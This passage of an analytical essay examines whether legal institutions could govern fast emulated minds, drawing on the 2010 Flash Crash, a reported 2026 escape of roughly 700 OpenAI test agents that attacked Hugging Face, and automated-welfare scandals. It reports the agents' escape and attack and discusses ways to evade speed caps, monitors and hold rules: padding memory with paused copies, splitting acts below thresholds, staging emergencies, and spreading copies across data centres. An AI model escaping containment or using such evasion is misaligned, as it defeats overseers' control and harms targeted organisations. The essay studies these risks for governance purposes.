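Individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture, a consulting firm, at 2:46:10. Orders went to other exchanges instead, and at 2:47:54 someone sold Accenture shares for one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Automatic safeguards contributed, because many firms' programs stopped trading when prices moved too far, which left few buyers. The market-wide halt did not trigger because it required a fall of 10 percent, and the Dow Jones index had fallen about 9 percent.

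Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. The exchanges then cancelled the most extreme trades. Nasdaq's threshold was 60 percent away from the market price, so someone who had sold at half price had no remedy under that rule.

### How long the public institutions took

The regulators published preliminary findings 12 days after the 36-minute event and a full report after 147 days, almost 6,000 times as long as the event itself. One reason for the delay, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*, was that the staff had to analyse data on 19 billion shares and the best quotes on every exchange for more than 7,800 securities in each millisecond of the day.

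Suppose a program reacts to a new price in five milliseconds, which is consistent with Kirilenko and colleagues' description of fast traders moving prices within "a few milliseconds", and a person at a screen takes one second. The program is then 200 times as fast. The last column shows how long a person would need to get as many chances to react as a program gets during each delay.

| Event | Time since the selling began | At the programs' pace |
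|---|---|---|
| Exchange software pauses the E-mini | 13 minutes | 2 days |
| Most prices back to normal | 36 minutes | 5 days |
| Preliminary official findings | 12 days | 7 years |
| Senate committee hearing | 14 days | 8 years |
| First new rule on halts in single shares | 35 days | 19 years |
| Full official report | 147 days | 80 years |
| Revised halts for shares and the whole market take effect | 2 years 11 months | 585 years |
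| Arrest of a trader | almost 5 years | 990 years |
| His sentence | 9 years 9 months | 1,950 years |

The last column measures only how much a program could do before each event, since a program doesn't experience the time. On the same scale, the five-second pause is equivalent to about 17 minutes.

The arrested trader was Navinder Singh Sarao, who worked from his parents' house in west London. British police detained him in April 2015 at the request of the United States. Prosecutors said he had used a program to place large sell orders for E-minis that he meant to cancel, which created a false impression that prices were about to fall. This practice is called spoofing. They said he had done this on many days, including the day of the crash. According to the criminal complaint, the exchange had questioned him about cancelled orders in 2010, so part of the five-year delay came after the exchange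 had noticed him.

His case shows that an institution can be slow to understand an event as well as slow to punish it. In 2010 the New York Times, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), read the official report as finding that manipulation had not caused the plunge. Five years later the same government charged him with manipulating the market that day. Researchers who have since re-examined the trading doubt that his orders caused the crash, partly because he had switched his program off shortly before the steepest fall. The cause is still in dispute after almost a decade of investigation.

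The law also changed too late to cover the crash. Congress expressly banned spoofing in July 2010, and the ban took effect a year later. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and the spoofing count had to be based on trading after the ban took effect. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home detention, after prosecutors praised his cooperation.

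He was 36 when police arrested him and 41 when he was sentenced. The programs were fast, but he lived at ordinary speed, so the court could sentence him while he probably still had decades to live. For an emulation running at 200 times human speed, the roughly five years between arrest and sentencing would have been about a thousand subjective years.

### The record of automatic halts

American exchanges adopted market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987 and, before 2010, had used them on only one day, in October 1997. Under the rules that followed the Flash Crash, summarised in Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a market fall of 7 or 13 percent stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. Individual shares have price bands around their average price over the previous five minutes, and trading in a share pauses if its price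 stays outside them. The rules also cover trading away from the exchanges, which closes the route that Accenture's orders took in 2010.

In March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, the 7 percent halt stopped the market on four days, and on three of them prices closed below the level that had triggered it. A halt is meant to interrupt a spiral of selling, not to prevent a fall, and investors had good reason to think companies were worth less, so the lower closes were not a failure. But on one day in August 2015, the price bands paused trading almost 1,300 times, and some of the pauses made it harder for traders to work out what investment funds were worth.

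China's experience was worse. In January 2016 its regulators introduced a rule that automatically halted trading when the market fell by 5 percent and again at 7 percent. The halts closed the market early on the first day and again on the fourth, as investors hurried to sell before trading stopped. Regulators suspended the rule that same day. They could correct it so quickly because everyone could see what it was doing.

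Trading halts work reasonably well where all the activity passes through a few exchanges and prices give a clear signal. Few offences among emulations would produce such a clear signal, so choosing what should trigger a halt would be much harder. Exchanges can also slow trading permanently, as one American exchange did by adding a 350-microsecond delay to incoming orders.

### AI agents in 2026

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions without a person approving each one. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental agents in what it believed was an isolated environment. About 700 escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, over roughly two and a half days.

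Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said in ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* that the company's security staff noticed a large number of attempts running in parallel and realised that this was no ordinary human attack. He added that when the company tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, automatic safety restrictions meant to prevent hacking blocked the investigation, and it had to switch to an open model that it could adapt and run itself.

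The attack was over by 13 July, a week before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI's efforts to contain them came too late to end it. Either Hugging Face's defenders stopped the agents or the agents' run ended. The timeline below compares each later event with the length of the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began | Attack lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
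| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its agents as the attackers | 9 | 4 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | 46 | 18 |
| 9 September | Senators send OpenAI questions | 60 | 24 |
| 29 September | First civil suit | 80 | 32 |
| 16 November | California sues | 128 | 51 |

A group of agents working at the same pace could have carried out about fifty such attacks, one after another, before California filed its case.

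Senators on a subcommittee of the Homeland Security committee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded information. On 30 September, Reuters reported that an official had confirmed an inquiry into several AI companies by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so it is poor evidence of how quickly the regulator responded.

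A public interest law group filed the September suit, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group asked the court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI said the suit had no merit. In a broader case, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled people about safety. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told his office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI had made 27 public (An ninh Thủ đô, 2026, *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*).

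No court had ruled on these allegations when California filed. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The injunction and the surrender of profits could matter far more if the state wins.

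OpenAI changed its own conduct sooner. Altman said the company had moved a quarter of its product engineers to security work (Infobae, *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado*, 2026). It also tightened the isolation of its test environments. Its recent public embarrassment gave it reason to do this without a court order, though lawsuits and inquiries probably added to the pressure.

Congress had passed no law in response by 1 December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill on frontier AI that one of its sponsors was rewriting to require more reporting of safety incidents. House members had also formed a caucus to act as a "rapid-response body" when AI systems malfunction. Its task is to assess causes and advise Congress, so it could not stop an attack in progress. Voters had an early say because midterm elections happened to fall on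 3 November, 115 days after the attack began. In an exit poll, more than half said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but the new Congress would not sit until January.

Australia's case is less well documented. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June. Reportedly, agents reached a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, OpenAI became aware of this in August and told the government on 10 September, and a parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October. If those dates are right, the government learned of the access after 84 days and parliament held its hearing after 110. OpenAI had known for between 10 and 40 of the 84 days, and for most of the rest apparently nobody was looking for such access.

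Blycha, Myint and colleagues, a group of lawyers and engineers, write in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that courts answer legal questions about agents "slowly, retrospectively", if at all. They are promoting their own system for registering agents and checking legal rules as the agents act, so they have an interest in making courts look too slow. The dates mostly support their claim about courts. But the Medicare delay came before any court was involved, so a faster judge would not have shortened it.

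### What carries over to emulations

An automatic halt stopped the crash in E-mini futures on 6 May 2010, but the exchanges' own staff had to cancel trades in shares. At Hugging Face, the first people to recognise the attack were security workers. Public institutions investigated afterwards in every case. The E-mini halt also depended on them to some extent, since exchanges design their safeguards under regulators' supervision. Regulators later made those safeguards stricter.

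Sandberg gives other examples in which people set a rule in advance and leave machines to apply it. An airbag's control unit decides whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, and Japan's earthquake warning system stops trains before the shaking reaches them. In these cases, as with the E-mini, the physical event is easy to recognise and stopping after a false alarm does little harm. Pausing an emulated person by mistake would be more serious.

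The incident's speed and numbers can be compared directly with those of emulations. If all 700 agents worked throughout, they did about 1,750 days of work in two and a half days. One emulation at *s* = 1,000 could do the same amount in 42 hours, and 700 copies of it could do it in under four minutes, apart from the time spent waiting for other computers to reply. Hugging Face's staff had days to notice something odd. In four minutes, they would have had little chance to do more than read the first alert.

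Where the harm happens matters as much as its speed. An exchange can stop trading because every order passes through its machines, and whoever runs an emulation's hardware could pause it in the same way. The Hugging Face attack crossed from one company's computers to another's, so no operator controlled the whole of it. If an emulation could move its copies between different companies' data centres, no single operator could pause them all. If it owned its hardware, someone else would have to stop it from outside.

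The legal response carries over less well to emulations. Trading programs and AI agents have no legal standing, and nobody tried to punish them. Legal action instead targeted Sarao and OpenAI, who live or operate in calendar time and have money, liberty or a reputation to lose. A human owner of an emulation could be liable in the same way, and would experience a ten-month case as ten months. An emulation without an owner would have to be liable itself, and would then experience delays of subjective centuries, which weaken deterrence.

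But emulations would have human motives, which could make them easier to govern than these machines. An emulation could understand a warning, want to keep its friends, fear a penalty, or report a colleague's crime within seconds. The same motives could also make a dishonest emulation harder to catch. The fund's program in 2010 did nothing to avoid the exchange's pause, whereas an emulation could study the threshold for a pause and keep each theft just below it.

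## Could fast minds be made to slow down or wait for human decisions?

Courts cannot run a thousand times faster, but governments could try to cap the speed at which anyone may run an emulation, hold certain actions by emulations until a human approves them, or keep human control of the servers, electricity and bank accounts they need. Nobody has tried any of this on an emulation, but some stock exchanges already delay traders' orders.

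### A legal limit on speed

If emulated minds were capped at human speed, they would experience a ten-month trial as ten months, just as humans do. A looser cap might be enough, since the threat in the earlier deterrence example still worked at about 36 times human speed. Speeding up trials would raise that limit and let a legislature allow a higher cap.

Biological people have a further reason to want a cap on speed. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property kept their historical frequency but on digital timescales, biological people could not expect to survive them all over a normal lifespan. At *s* = 1,000, an upheaval that comes once in a subjective century would come every five weeks. Their remedy is extremely stable institutions, but a cap would also make upheavals less frequent in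 calendar time.

But a speed cap does not limit the number of copies. If the work can be divided, a thousand copies at human speed can do roughly as much as one emulation running a thousand times faster. The cap therefore helps deterrence more than correction, because each copy would experience the court's delays as a human does. A fraud that a thousand copies could share would still spread about as far before a court stopped it as one run by a single fast emulation. To prevent that, a government would also have to limit copying.

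For the same reason, a speed cap might cost less than it seems to. By the earlier formula, an hour of experience costs *c* + *m*/*s*, where *c* is the cost of computing, *m* the cost of memory and *s* the speed. If computing and memory are equally expensive, an hour costs about a tenth more under a cap of ten times human speed than it would at a thousand times. If memory costs ten times as much as computing, as it might on early hardware, the cap roughly doubles the cost. The cap would do more harm to work in which each step depends on the last, such as a long line of research, because extra copies cannot shorten it.

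### How inspectors could check a cap, and how operators could cheat

The most detailed scheme for limiting computing speed concerns AI models. Anthony Aguirre's *How to not build AGI* (2025) proposes preventing AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work, largely through controls on chips. Manufacturers could build chips that connect only to approved partners and run only while they hold a current permit. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering signed messages. If it replies within a thousandth of a second, it must be within 150 kilometres of the sender, because no message travels faster than light. Restricting connections would directly affect fast emulations, which need many chips in constant contact.

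Aguirre proposes a hard cap of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second on any AI system. Under Aguirre's *Compute accounting technical details*, a linked cluster of specialised chips capable of more than 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second would also need regular permission from a remote authority. If Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate for simplified neurons is right, the permission rule would begin to apply to emulated minds at between 3 and 39 times human speed, and the hard cap at between 290 and 3,900 times, so the hard cap might still allow a thousandfold speed-up.

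The total number of operations per second does not show how fast the minds are running, however, because the same machines could run a thousand minds at human speed or one mind a thousand times faster. Memory use can distinguish the two cases, because a faster emulation needs no more memory than a slower one. If an inspector found a site doing the arithmetic of a thousand human-speed brains with memory for only ten, any emulations there would have to be running at about a hundred times human speed. An operator could defeat this test by buying extra memory and filling it with paused copies, so that the site appeared to be running many minds at human speed.

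Inspectors could also compare how much time an emulation remembers with how much has passed since it started. One that started five years ago and remembers fifty years of life since then has averaged ten times human speed. The operator could evade this check by ending each copy after a job and starting again from a saved state, but would lose whatever the copy had learned. A stronger check would be for the chip to sign a record of how much simulated brain activity it computes per second of clock time. Aguirre describes similar signed proofs for AI training, but for emulations they would work only on chips that refuse to run unapproved software.

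Heavy computing is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. The forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* puts the brain at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, which one H100, a common AI chip, can match while drawing 700 watts. A mind at *s* = 1,000 would then need 700 kilowatts, about as much as 600 American homes. With the same type of chip, the estimate from Zanichelli and colleagues implies between 18 and 240 megawatts, which any electricity company would notice. But on the forum post's figure, a mind at ten times human speed needs only 7 kilowatts, about as much as an electric shower, and chips keep improving. Aguirre cites a study in which the cost of a given performance fell by about 30 percent a year. At that rate it falls a hundredfold in 13 years, and he accepts that caps will become harder to maintain.

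Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society would need to be able to govern any hardware that can run a mind, including private computers, partly because owners could otherwise imprison or abuse emulations in secret. They suggest software inspectors that forget everything except whether they found a crime, and they warn that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide. Computing on encrypted data is now so slow that emulations hidden this way would lose much of their speed, though that may change. All of these checks would also work only if criminals could not break into the chips. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), who asked whether researchers should develop brain emulation in the open, thought the answer depended on whether anyone can keep the host computers secure.

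### Holding an act until a person approves it

A hold-and-approve rule lets emulations think at any speed, but software blocks certain acts until a named person approves them. The obvious candidates are acts that nobody can undo and acts that reach outside the emulations' own world, such as deleting someone's last copy, publishing dangerous information, starting heavy machinery, making large payments, or copying a mind to another company's servers.

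The price of waiting follows from Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a task must run at human speed, the overall speed-up is

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

Suppose a project would take a person a hundred days, including one day to get an approval. An emulation at *s* = 1,000 does the other 99 days' work in under two and a half hours and finishes in 1.1 days, about 91 times as fast as the person.

| Share of the task at human speed | Overall speed-up at *s* = 10 | At *s* = 100 | At *s* = 1,000 |
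|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |

If approvals take up a tenth of the task, going from a hundred to a thousand times human speed gains almost nothing. A hold rule would therefore remove much of the reason to run fast in the activities it covers, and nobody would have to measure speed. It would also waste less labour than the table suggests, because a waiting emulation can work on something else, or its operator can pause it and pay only for storage. The main drawback is that results arrive later, and the delay depends heavily on the queue. If the approval in the example sits in a clerk's inbox for a week, the project takes about seven days and the speed-up falls to about 14 times.

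There would soon be too few human reviewers. A person who spends ten minutes on each request gets through 48 in an eight-hour day. An emulation at *s* = 1,000 that makes one request per subjective day makes 1,000 per calendar day and would need 21 reviewers. If it makes one request per subjective year, one reviewer can cover about 17 such emulations. A rule requiring human approval would have to be limited to rare acts, or reviewers would start approving requests without reading them.

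Sandberg describes this pressure among drone pilots. As the machines get faster, the human in the loop becomes the slowest part and gets blamed for poor performance and morally doubtful actions. A reviewer of emulations would also face far better-prepared applicants. While the reviewer reads for ten minutes, an applicant at *s* = 1,000 has about a week to polish its answer to the next question.

Emulations could evade the rule by splitting a large act into many small ones. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting deposits to stay below that figure is a crime. A similar ban would need software that adds up the acts of every copy in a group. Emergencies are harder to deal with. Sandberg notes that waiting in a dangerous situation can be worse than taking a risk, and an emulation defending a hospital's network can't wait until morning for permission to cut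 off an attacker. But any exemption for emergencies gives dishonest emulations a reason to stage emergencies.

### What stock exchanges found when they slowed trading

Some exchanges already limit the advantage of speed. IEX, an American exchange, sends incoming orders through a coil of fibre that delays them by 350 microseconds, so that it can update prices before a faster trader exploits old ones. A batch auction instead collects orders for a short interval and executes them together at one price, so a trader who is a microsecond faster gains almost nothing.

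Batching would probably save investors a modest amount. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill studied messages to the London Stock Exchange about its hundred largest companies. They found about one race per minute in each share, usually won by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and that races made up around a fifth of trading volume. They estimated that a design without races would cut investors' trading costs by 17 percent, and that races cost investors about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. These estimates were calculated from an exchange that had not adopted batching, so they do not show how a batching exchange would perform.

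Exchanges that imposed delays have had mixed results. IEX has survived and handles a few percent of American share trading. NYSE American copied its delay in 2017 and dropped it in 2019, after it attracted little business. In 2015 Alpha, a Canadian exchange, began delaying many orders by one to three milliseconds. One group of researchers concluded that this raised trading costs on rival exchanges, while a Bank of Canada study found no harm to the market as a whole. Taiwan's stock exchange ran batch auctions for years, gradually shortened the interval between them to five seconds, and switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

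These delays were never meant to give people time to think, and a human regulator can do nothing useful during either IEX's delay or Taiwan's interval. At *s* = 1,000, an emulation would experience the first as a third of a second and the second as 83 minutes. The exchanges are better evidence that a rule can control when an order takes effect, however fast the trader thinks, which is much easier to enforce than a limit on thinking speed. They also suggest that a venue that slows its customers while its rivals do not tends to stay small or give up.

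### Control of servers, power and bank accounts

An emulation stops when its hardware stops, so the hardware's owner can stop it. Aguirre's expiring permits would give courts that power too. A permit server would renew each machine's permission at fixed intervals, and a court could halt an emulation by blocking the next renewal. With a one-hour permit, an emulation at *s* = 1,000 would still have up to six weeks of its own time after the order. With a one-second permit, it would have up to about 17 minutes. Very short permits are risky because a fault in the permit server would pause everyone who depended on it. Aguirre suggests that a permit could require signatures from several authorities, which would make it harder for one of them to cut off an opponent.

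Liability would put pressure on the people who run the machines. For the most dangerous AI systems, Aguirre proposes strict liability, under which the company pays for harm without proof of carelessness. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the whole loss from any company involved. American law already imposes strict liability on people who transport explosives and other very hazardous materials. Aguirre also proposes personal liability for executives in serious cases, because lawsuits take years and often end in fines that barely affect large companies.

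A human host lives at the same speed as the courts, so even a slow court gives the host a strong reason to vet customers, keep logs and pause suspicious emulations at once. Liability for the host may also be the only threat that reaches some offenders. Bostrom and Shulman observe that personal punishment would not deter minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a group, so the law might have to target their creators. But if fast emulations owned or managed the hosting company, court delays would again weaken deterrence. A legislature could require the company to have human directors who are personally liable, and to carry enough insurance to cover a serious theft.

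Cutting off power or money is cruder than revoking a permit. A power cut would destroy whatever an emulation had experienced since its last backup, so any order should require the host to save the emulation's state first. Switching off a whole building would also stop every innocent mind inside, and few officials would dare to do it once a city's hospitals and payments ran on those machines. Freezing a bank account avoids both problems, but it works only on an emulation that has to keep paying for its computing.

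### How a court could freeze software that can move

English courts have granted freezing orders since 1975 to stop defendants from moving assets before trial. A judge can make one without warning the defendant. A bank that knows about the order and helps to break it risks punishment for contempt of court. The applicant usually has to promise compensation in case the order turns out to be unjustified. A court could adapt these rules to emulations by making an order that names the suspect and all its copies, and binds hosts, network operators and banks. Hosts would need a shared register of identities to know whom they were running.

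An emulated mind's size would at first help a court by slowing its escape. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified human brain takes up one to three petabytes. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, one petabyte takes 22 hours to send and three take 67, so an emergency order signed after twelve hours could catch the suspect in transit. At *s* = 1,000, the shorter transfer would take two and a half subjective years.

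But links a hundred times faster would cut the transfer time to about 13 minutes, and an offender who sent a copy abroad before committing the crime would then have to send only recent memories. Bostrom and Shulman expect that groups of copies with shared goals could spread over several countries and so withstand action by any one country. The court also has to know whom to freeze. In July 2026, after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to work out that the agents were its own.

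The great advantage of freezing an emulated suspect, if the court can find it, is that it does not age, forget evidence or commit further offences while paused, and a ten-month case takes none of its subjective time. The harm is that everyone else carries on. If the suspect's friends run at *s* = 1,000, it misses 500 days of their lives during a twelve-hour pause and about 830 years during a ten-month one. An innocent suspect would wake with its savings intact but everybody it knew gone, and money could not make up for that loss.

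### Whether anyone could afford to hold back

Competition between countries is probably the most serious objection to all of these measures. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that when economies double in weeks, a country that gives up a growth advantage could quickly fall behind in wealth and military power. Other countries might then drop their own rules to avoid falling behind, or lose the power to keep them. He was discussing rules against copying workers and deleting them after use, but his reasoning applies to any rule that slows growth.

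How much an economy loses by limiting the speed of minds depends on how fast economies are growing. Take two equal economies that would each double every month, and suppose a speed limit cuts one's growth rate by a tenth. After a year the unrestricted economy is 2.3 times as large. If both would double only every 15 years, as the world economy does now, the gap is half of one percent after a year and still less than 5 percent after a decade. So a speed limit reduces output only slightly until fast growth arrives, and greatly afterward, when courts need the limit most. Hanson assumes competitive markets with little regulation throughout his forecast, so his typical speed of a thousand times human describes a world without an effective limit.

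Sandberg reports a model in which teams race to build a powerful technology and safety work slows each team down. The teams usually skimp on safety, and they do so more when they know how far ahead their rivals are. Bostrom and Shulman advise the most ethically concerned countries and companies not to adopt burdensome rules alone, and prefer joint action. Shulman thinks that a treaty between distrustful states would fail without inspections, and that enforcing such rules might be difficult without police who are emulations.

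Some facts favour a treaty. Aguirre points out that one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, makes most of the chips. A few governments could therefore control supply for now, though perhaps not once emulations were designing and building their own factories. He also notes that armies have never bred cloned soldiers, although they probably could. This example is weak, because clones take eighteen years to grow up, so no country could have used them to win a war by surprise.

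A narrower cap would reduce the penalty. A government could leave chip design and accounting at full speed and limit only trading, lobbying, policing and the control of weapons. But a slow official can consult a fast adviser, who at *s* = 1,000 does a full day's analysis in 86 seconds. Narrow rules would therefore work better if they slowed acts rather than minds, as a batch auction does by executing orders together at set times, however quickly anyone thought of them.

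### Whether slowing a mind harms it

George Dvorsky, reporting for Gizmodo on a talk by Sandberg, asked whether an emulation has a right to live in real time so that it can deal properly with the biological world. *Random Rights Are Bad*, a post on Hanson's blog, quotes his question alongside a list of proposed rights that begins with a right not to be shut down against one's will. A cap at human speed would respect the right to real time, and arguably guarantee it, but the court-ordered freeze would violate the right against shutdown, at least temporarily.

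Whether a speed cap shortens an emulation's subjective life depends on what ends that life. Mogensen's *Welfare and felt duration* suggests that the value of pains and pleasures depends on how long they feel, and less obviously on how long they last by the clock. If so, 300 good subjective years spread over three centuries are worth as much as the same 300 years packed into four months. An emulation whose mind wears out after a few subjective centuries, as Hanson expects, would then lose little under a cap. One that expects its hardware or its government to fail in thirty calendar years would get only 300 subjective years at *s* = 10, instead of 30,000 at *s* = 1,000.

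Slowing one emulation alone is worse for it than slowing everyone. If a court slowed an emulation to human speed while its friends stayed at *s* = 1,000, they would live 83 years for each month of its life, and it would in effect be exiled. A general cap keeps friends together, but it also limits people who have done nothing wrong, so there is a case for compensating them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI systems restricted for public safety be compensated once the danger has passed. Emulations could receive the same, perhaps as guaranteed running time.

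## Could automatic rules and software judges enforce the law at high speed?

Besides slowing fast minds down, a society could narrow the gap between them and the courts by letting software apply the law, since software can run as fast as the minds it governs. Software could block forbidden acts, detect and penalise offences without waiting for an official, or rule on disputes. Banks already block payments automatically, and many cities use cameras and software to fine speeding drivers. Software judges have so far appeared mainly in experiments. Nobody has tried any of this on an emulation, so the evidence comes from human populations, and any calculations for faster ones are extrapolations.

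### Making a forbidden act fail

A legislature or an operator can build a rule into a system by first stating it as a condition that software can check, such as "no payment larger than the balance". Engineers then put a program called a gate in front of whatever the rule protects. Every request has to pass through the gate, which carries out only those that meet the condition. A gate of this kind declines a shopper's bank card at the till.

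Such rules avoid both problems that delay causes for courts. The offender's patience doesn't matter, because there is no later penalty to discount, and there is no correction lag, because the harm never happens. A ten-millisecond check would feel like ten seconds to an emulation at *s* = 1,000, which is tolerable for a bank transfer.

But the gate's condition has to be exact, and offenders must have no way around it. Software can easily compare a payment with a balance, but it has much more trouble telling whether a seller lied to a buyer, because that depends on what each of them knew. When one exchange slowed trading in Accenture shares during the Flash Crash, traders' orders went to other exchanges.

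Blycha and colleagues recently proposed an ambitious plan for gates of this kind, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) for AI agents. A public registry would record each agent and the person or company legally responsible for it. Machine-readable legal terms attached to each agent would set out what it may do. Whenever the agent tried to do something the terms cover, software called a "legal interlock" would check the act against the terms and the law in force at that moment, and enforce the result. The agent would carry proof of its authority, which a bank or another company could verify before dealing with the agent. Courts and legislatures would carry on as before.

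AULA would help most with finding out who is responsible, which took OpenAI a week after the Hugging Face attack. The escaped agents would have been unlikely to present credentials, but a company that admitted only registered agents could have refused them for lacking any. Blycha and colleagues note that banks have already begun blocking outside agents, partly because there is no agreed way to verify them. They want the registry to be independent of AI companies, so that no company judges its own case, and they accept that it would reduce harm more as more participants registered. They are now running simulations on a supercomputer to measure the benefit, but have not yet published results.

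AULA is less suited to emulations because it relies on a legal person who is responsible for the agent and operates at the speed of the courts. An emulation with rights of its own would presumably be its own legal person. The registry could identify it and the interlock could block its acts, but there would be no separate, human-speed party to sue. A government could require every emulation to have a human or an insured company as guarantor, but emulations would then depend on others being willing to vouch for them.

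### When the trigger and the harm come apart

An automatic penalty takes effect after the act. Software monitors a stream of data and imposes a fine, a pause or a loss of access when the data match a trigger that officials set in advance. The person penalized can object afterwards.

Automatic enforcement largely solves the problem of delayed deterrence. In the earlier example, the threat of punishment after eighteen months deterred minds running at up to about 36 times human speed. If the penalty comes after one minute, the same formula gives a limit of about 28 million times human speed, well above the million or so that Hanson thinks hardware might allow.

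The hard part of automatic enforcement is penalising the right people. Sandberg argues that an automatic rule needs a trigger that is necessary and sufficient for the harm. Otherwise the software will raise false alarms when the trigger occurs without the harm, or miss offences when the harm occurs without the trigger.

Suppose a government wants to stop thieves from copying stolen minds, and orders hosts to pause the copies of anyone who starts more than 1,000 in an hour. During an epidemic, a hospital starts 5,000 copies of a nurse who consented, and the host pauses them all. A thief starts 900 stolen copies an hour, and the host does nothing. Lowering the threshold would catch the thief but would also pause more hospitals' copies. Checking for consent would improve the rule a lot, but the software would have to tell real consent from forged or coerced consent.

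Sandberg describes a false alarm in the oil market. In 2013 the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur war of forty years earlier, and oil prices jumped. Traders were competing to react first, so checking the message would have been too slow. Enforcement programs don't face rivals in the same way, but if an offender can do great damage in a minute, their designers will be under similar pressure to let them act on thin evidence. Sandberg also warns that automatic trading halts stop only the events their designers described in advance, and can create a false sense of security about everything else.

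Speed makes small error rates matter more. If a million emulations run at *s* = 1,000 and software checks one act by each of them per subjective hour, it makes 24 billion checks per calendar day. If it wrongly flags one innocent act in a million, it imposes 24,000 unjust penalties a day, compared with 24 for a million people living at human speed. If only one act in ten million is an offence, about nine in ten penalties fall on the innocent, even when the software catches almost every offender.

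Anyone wrongly penalised would then need to appeal, and a month-long human appeal would last 83 years for them. So there is a good case for limiting automatic penalties to ones that a court can later undo, such as a refundable fine or a freeze on a single account.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits

In July 2016 the Australian government began using software to find people whom its welfare agency had overpaid, a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered much longer periods, usually a year. The program spread a year's earnings evenly over 26 fortnights and left it to recipients to prove that their income had been uneven.

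Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. Averaging would assign them A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work, so the program would calculate a debt they didn't owe. It could also miss real overpayments. Someone who claimed all year and hid A$2,000 earned in a single fortnight would average A$77 a fortnight, below the roughly A$100 that recipients could earn without losing any benefit.

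The agency had previously made about 20,000 such checks a year, and at the scheme's height it reportedly made 20,000 a week. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. Blycha and colleagues cite the scheme as an example of automated decisions harming many people without adequate legal control.

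Slow judges caused only a small part of the delay in stopping the scheme. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would need new legislation. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt, but the tribunal did not publish these decisions and the agency did not appeal, so nobody else benefited. In June 2017 a Senate committee recommended suspending the scheme, but the government continued it and conceded only in November 2019, when it faced a test case in the Federal Court. Automation had sped up the demands for money about fiftyfold, but people still had to object one at a time.

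In the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, by contrast, from 2013 the tax authority used a program that scored claims for risk and chose which ones officials should check by hand. The program treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. When officials found a small mistake, such as a missing signature or partly unpaid fees, they often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Estimates at the time of the parliamentary inquiry put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, and the government later recognised many more. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

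| Event | Time after the scheme began | At *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: Senate committee recommends suspension | 11 months | 900 years |
| Australia: government concedes in court | 3 years 4 months | 3,300 years |
| Australia: royal commission reports | 7 years | 7,000 years |
| Netherlands: ombudsman criticises the tax authority | about 4 years | 4,000 years |
| Netherlands: highest administrative court changes its reading | about 6 years | 6,000 years |
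| Netherlands: parliamentary inquiry reports | about 7 years | 7,000 years |

Human review does not guarantee a quick correction. The officials who reviewed the Dutch cases didn't know why the program had flagged a claim, and the courts supported the penalty. In both countries, most victims had little money and found it hard to get a lawyer. Wrongly accused emulations might do better, since each could spend subjective months preparing a defence before a human official had read the first complaint, but they would still have to wait for the official.

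### Language models as judges

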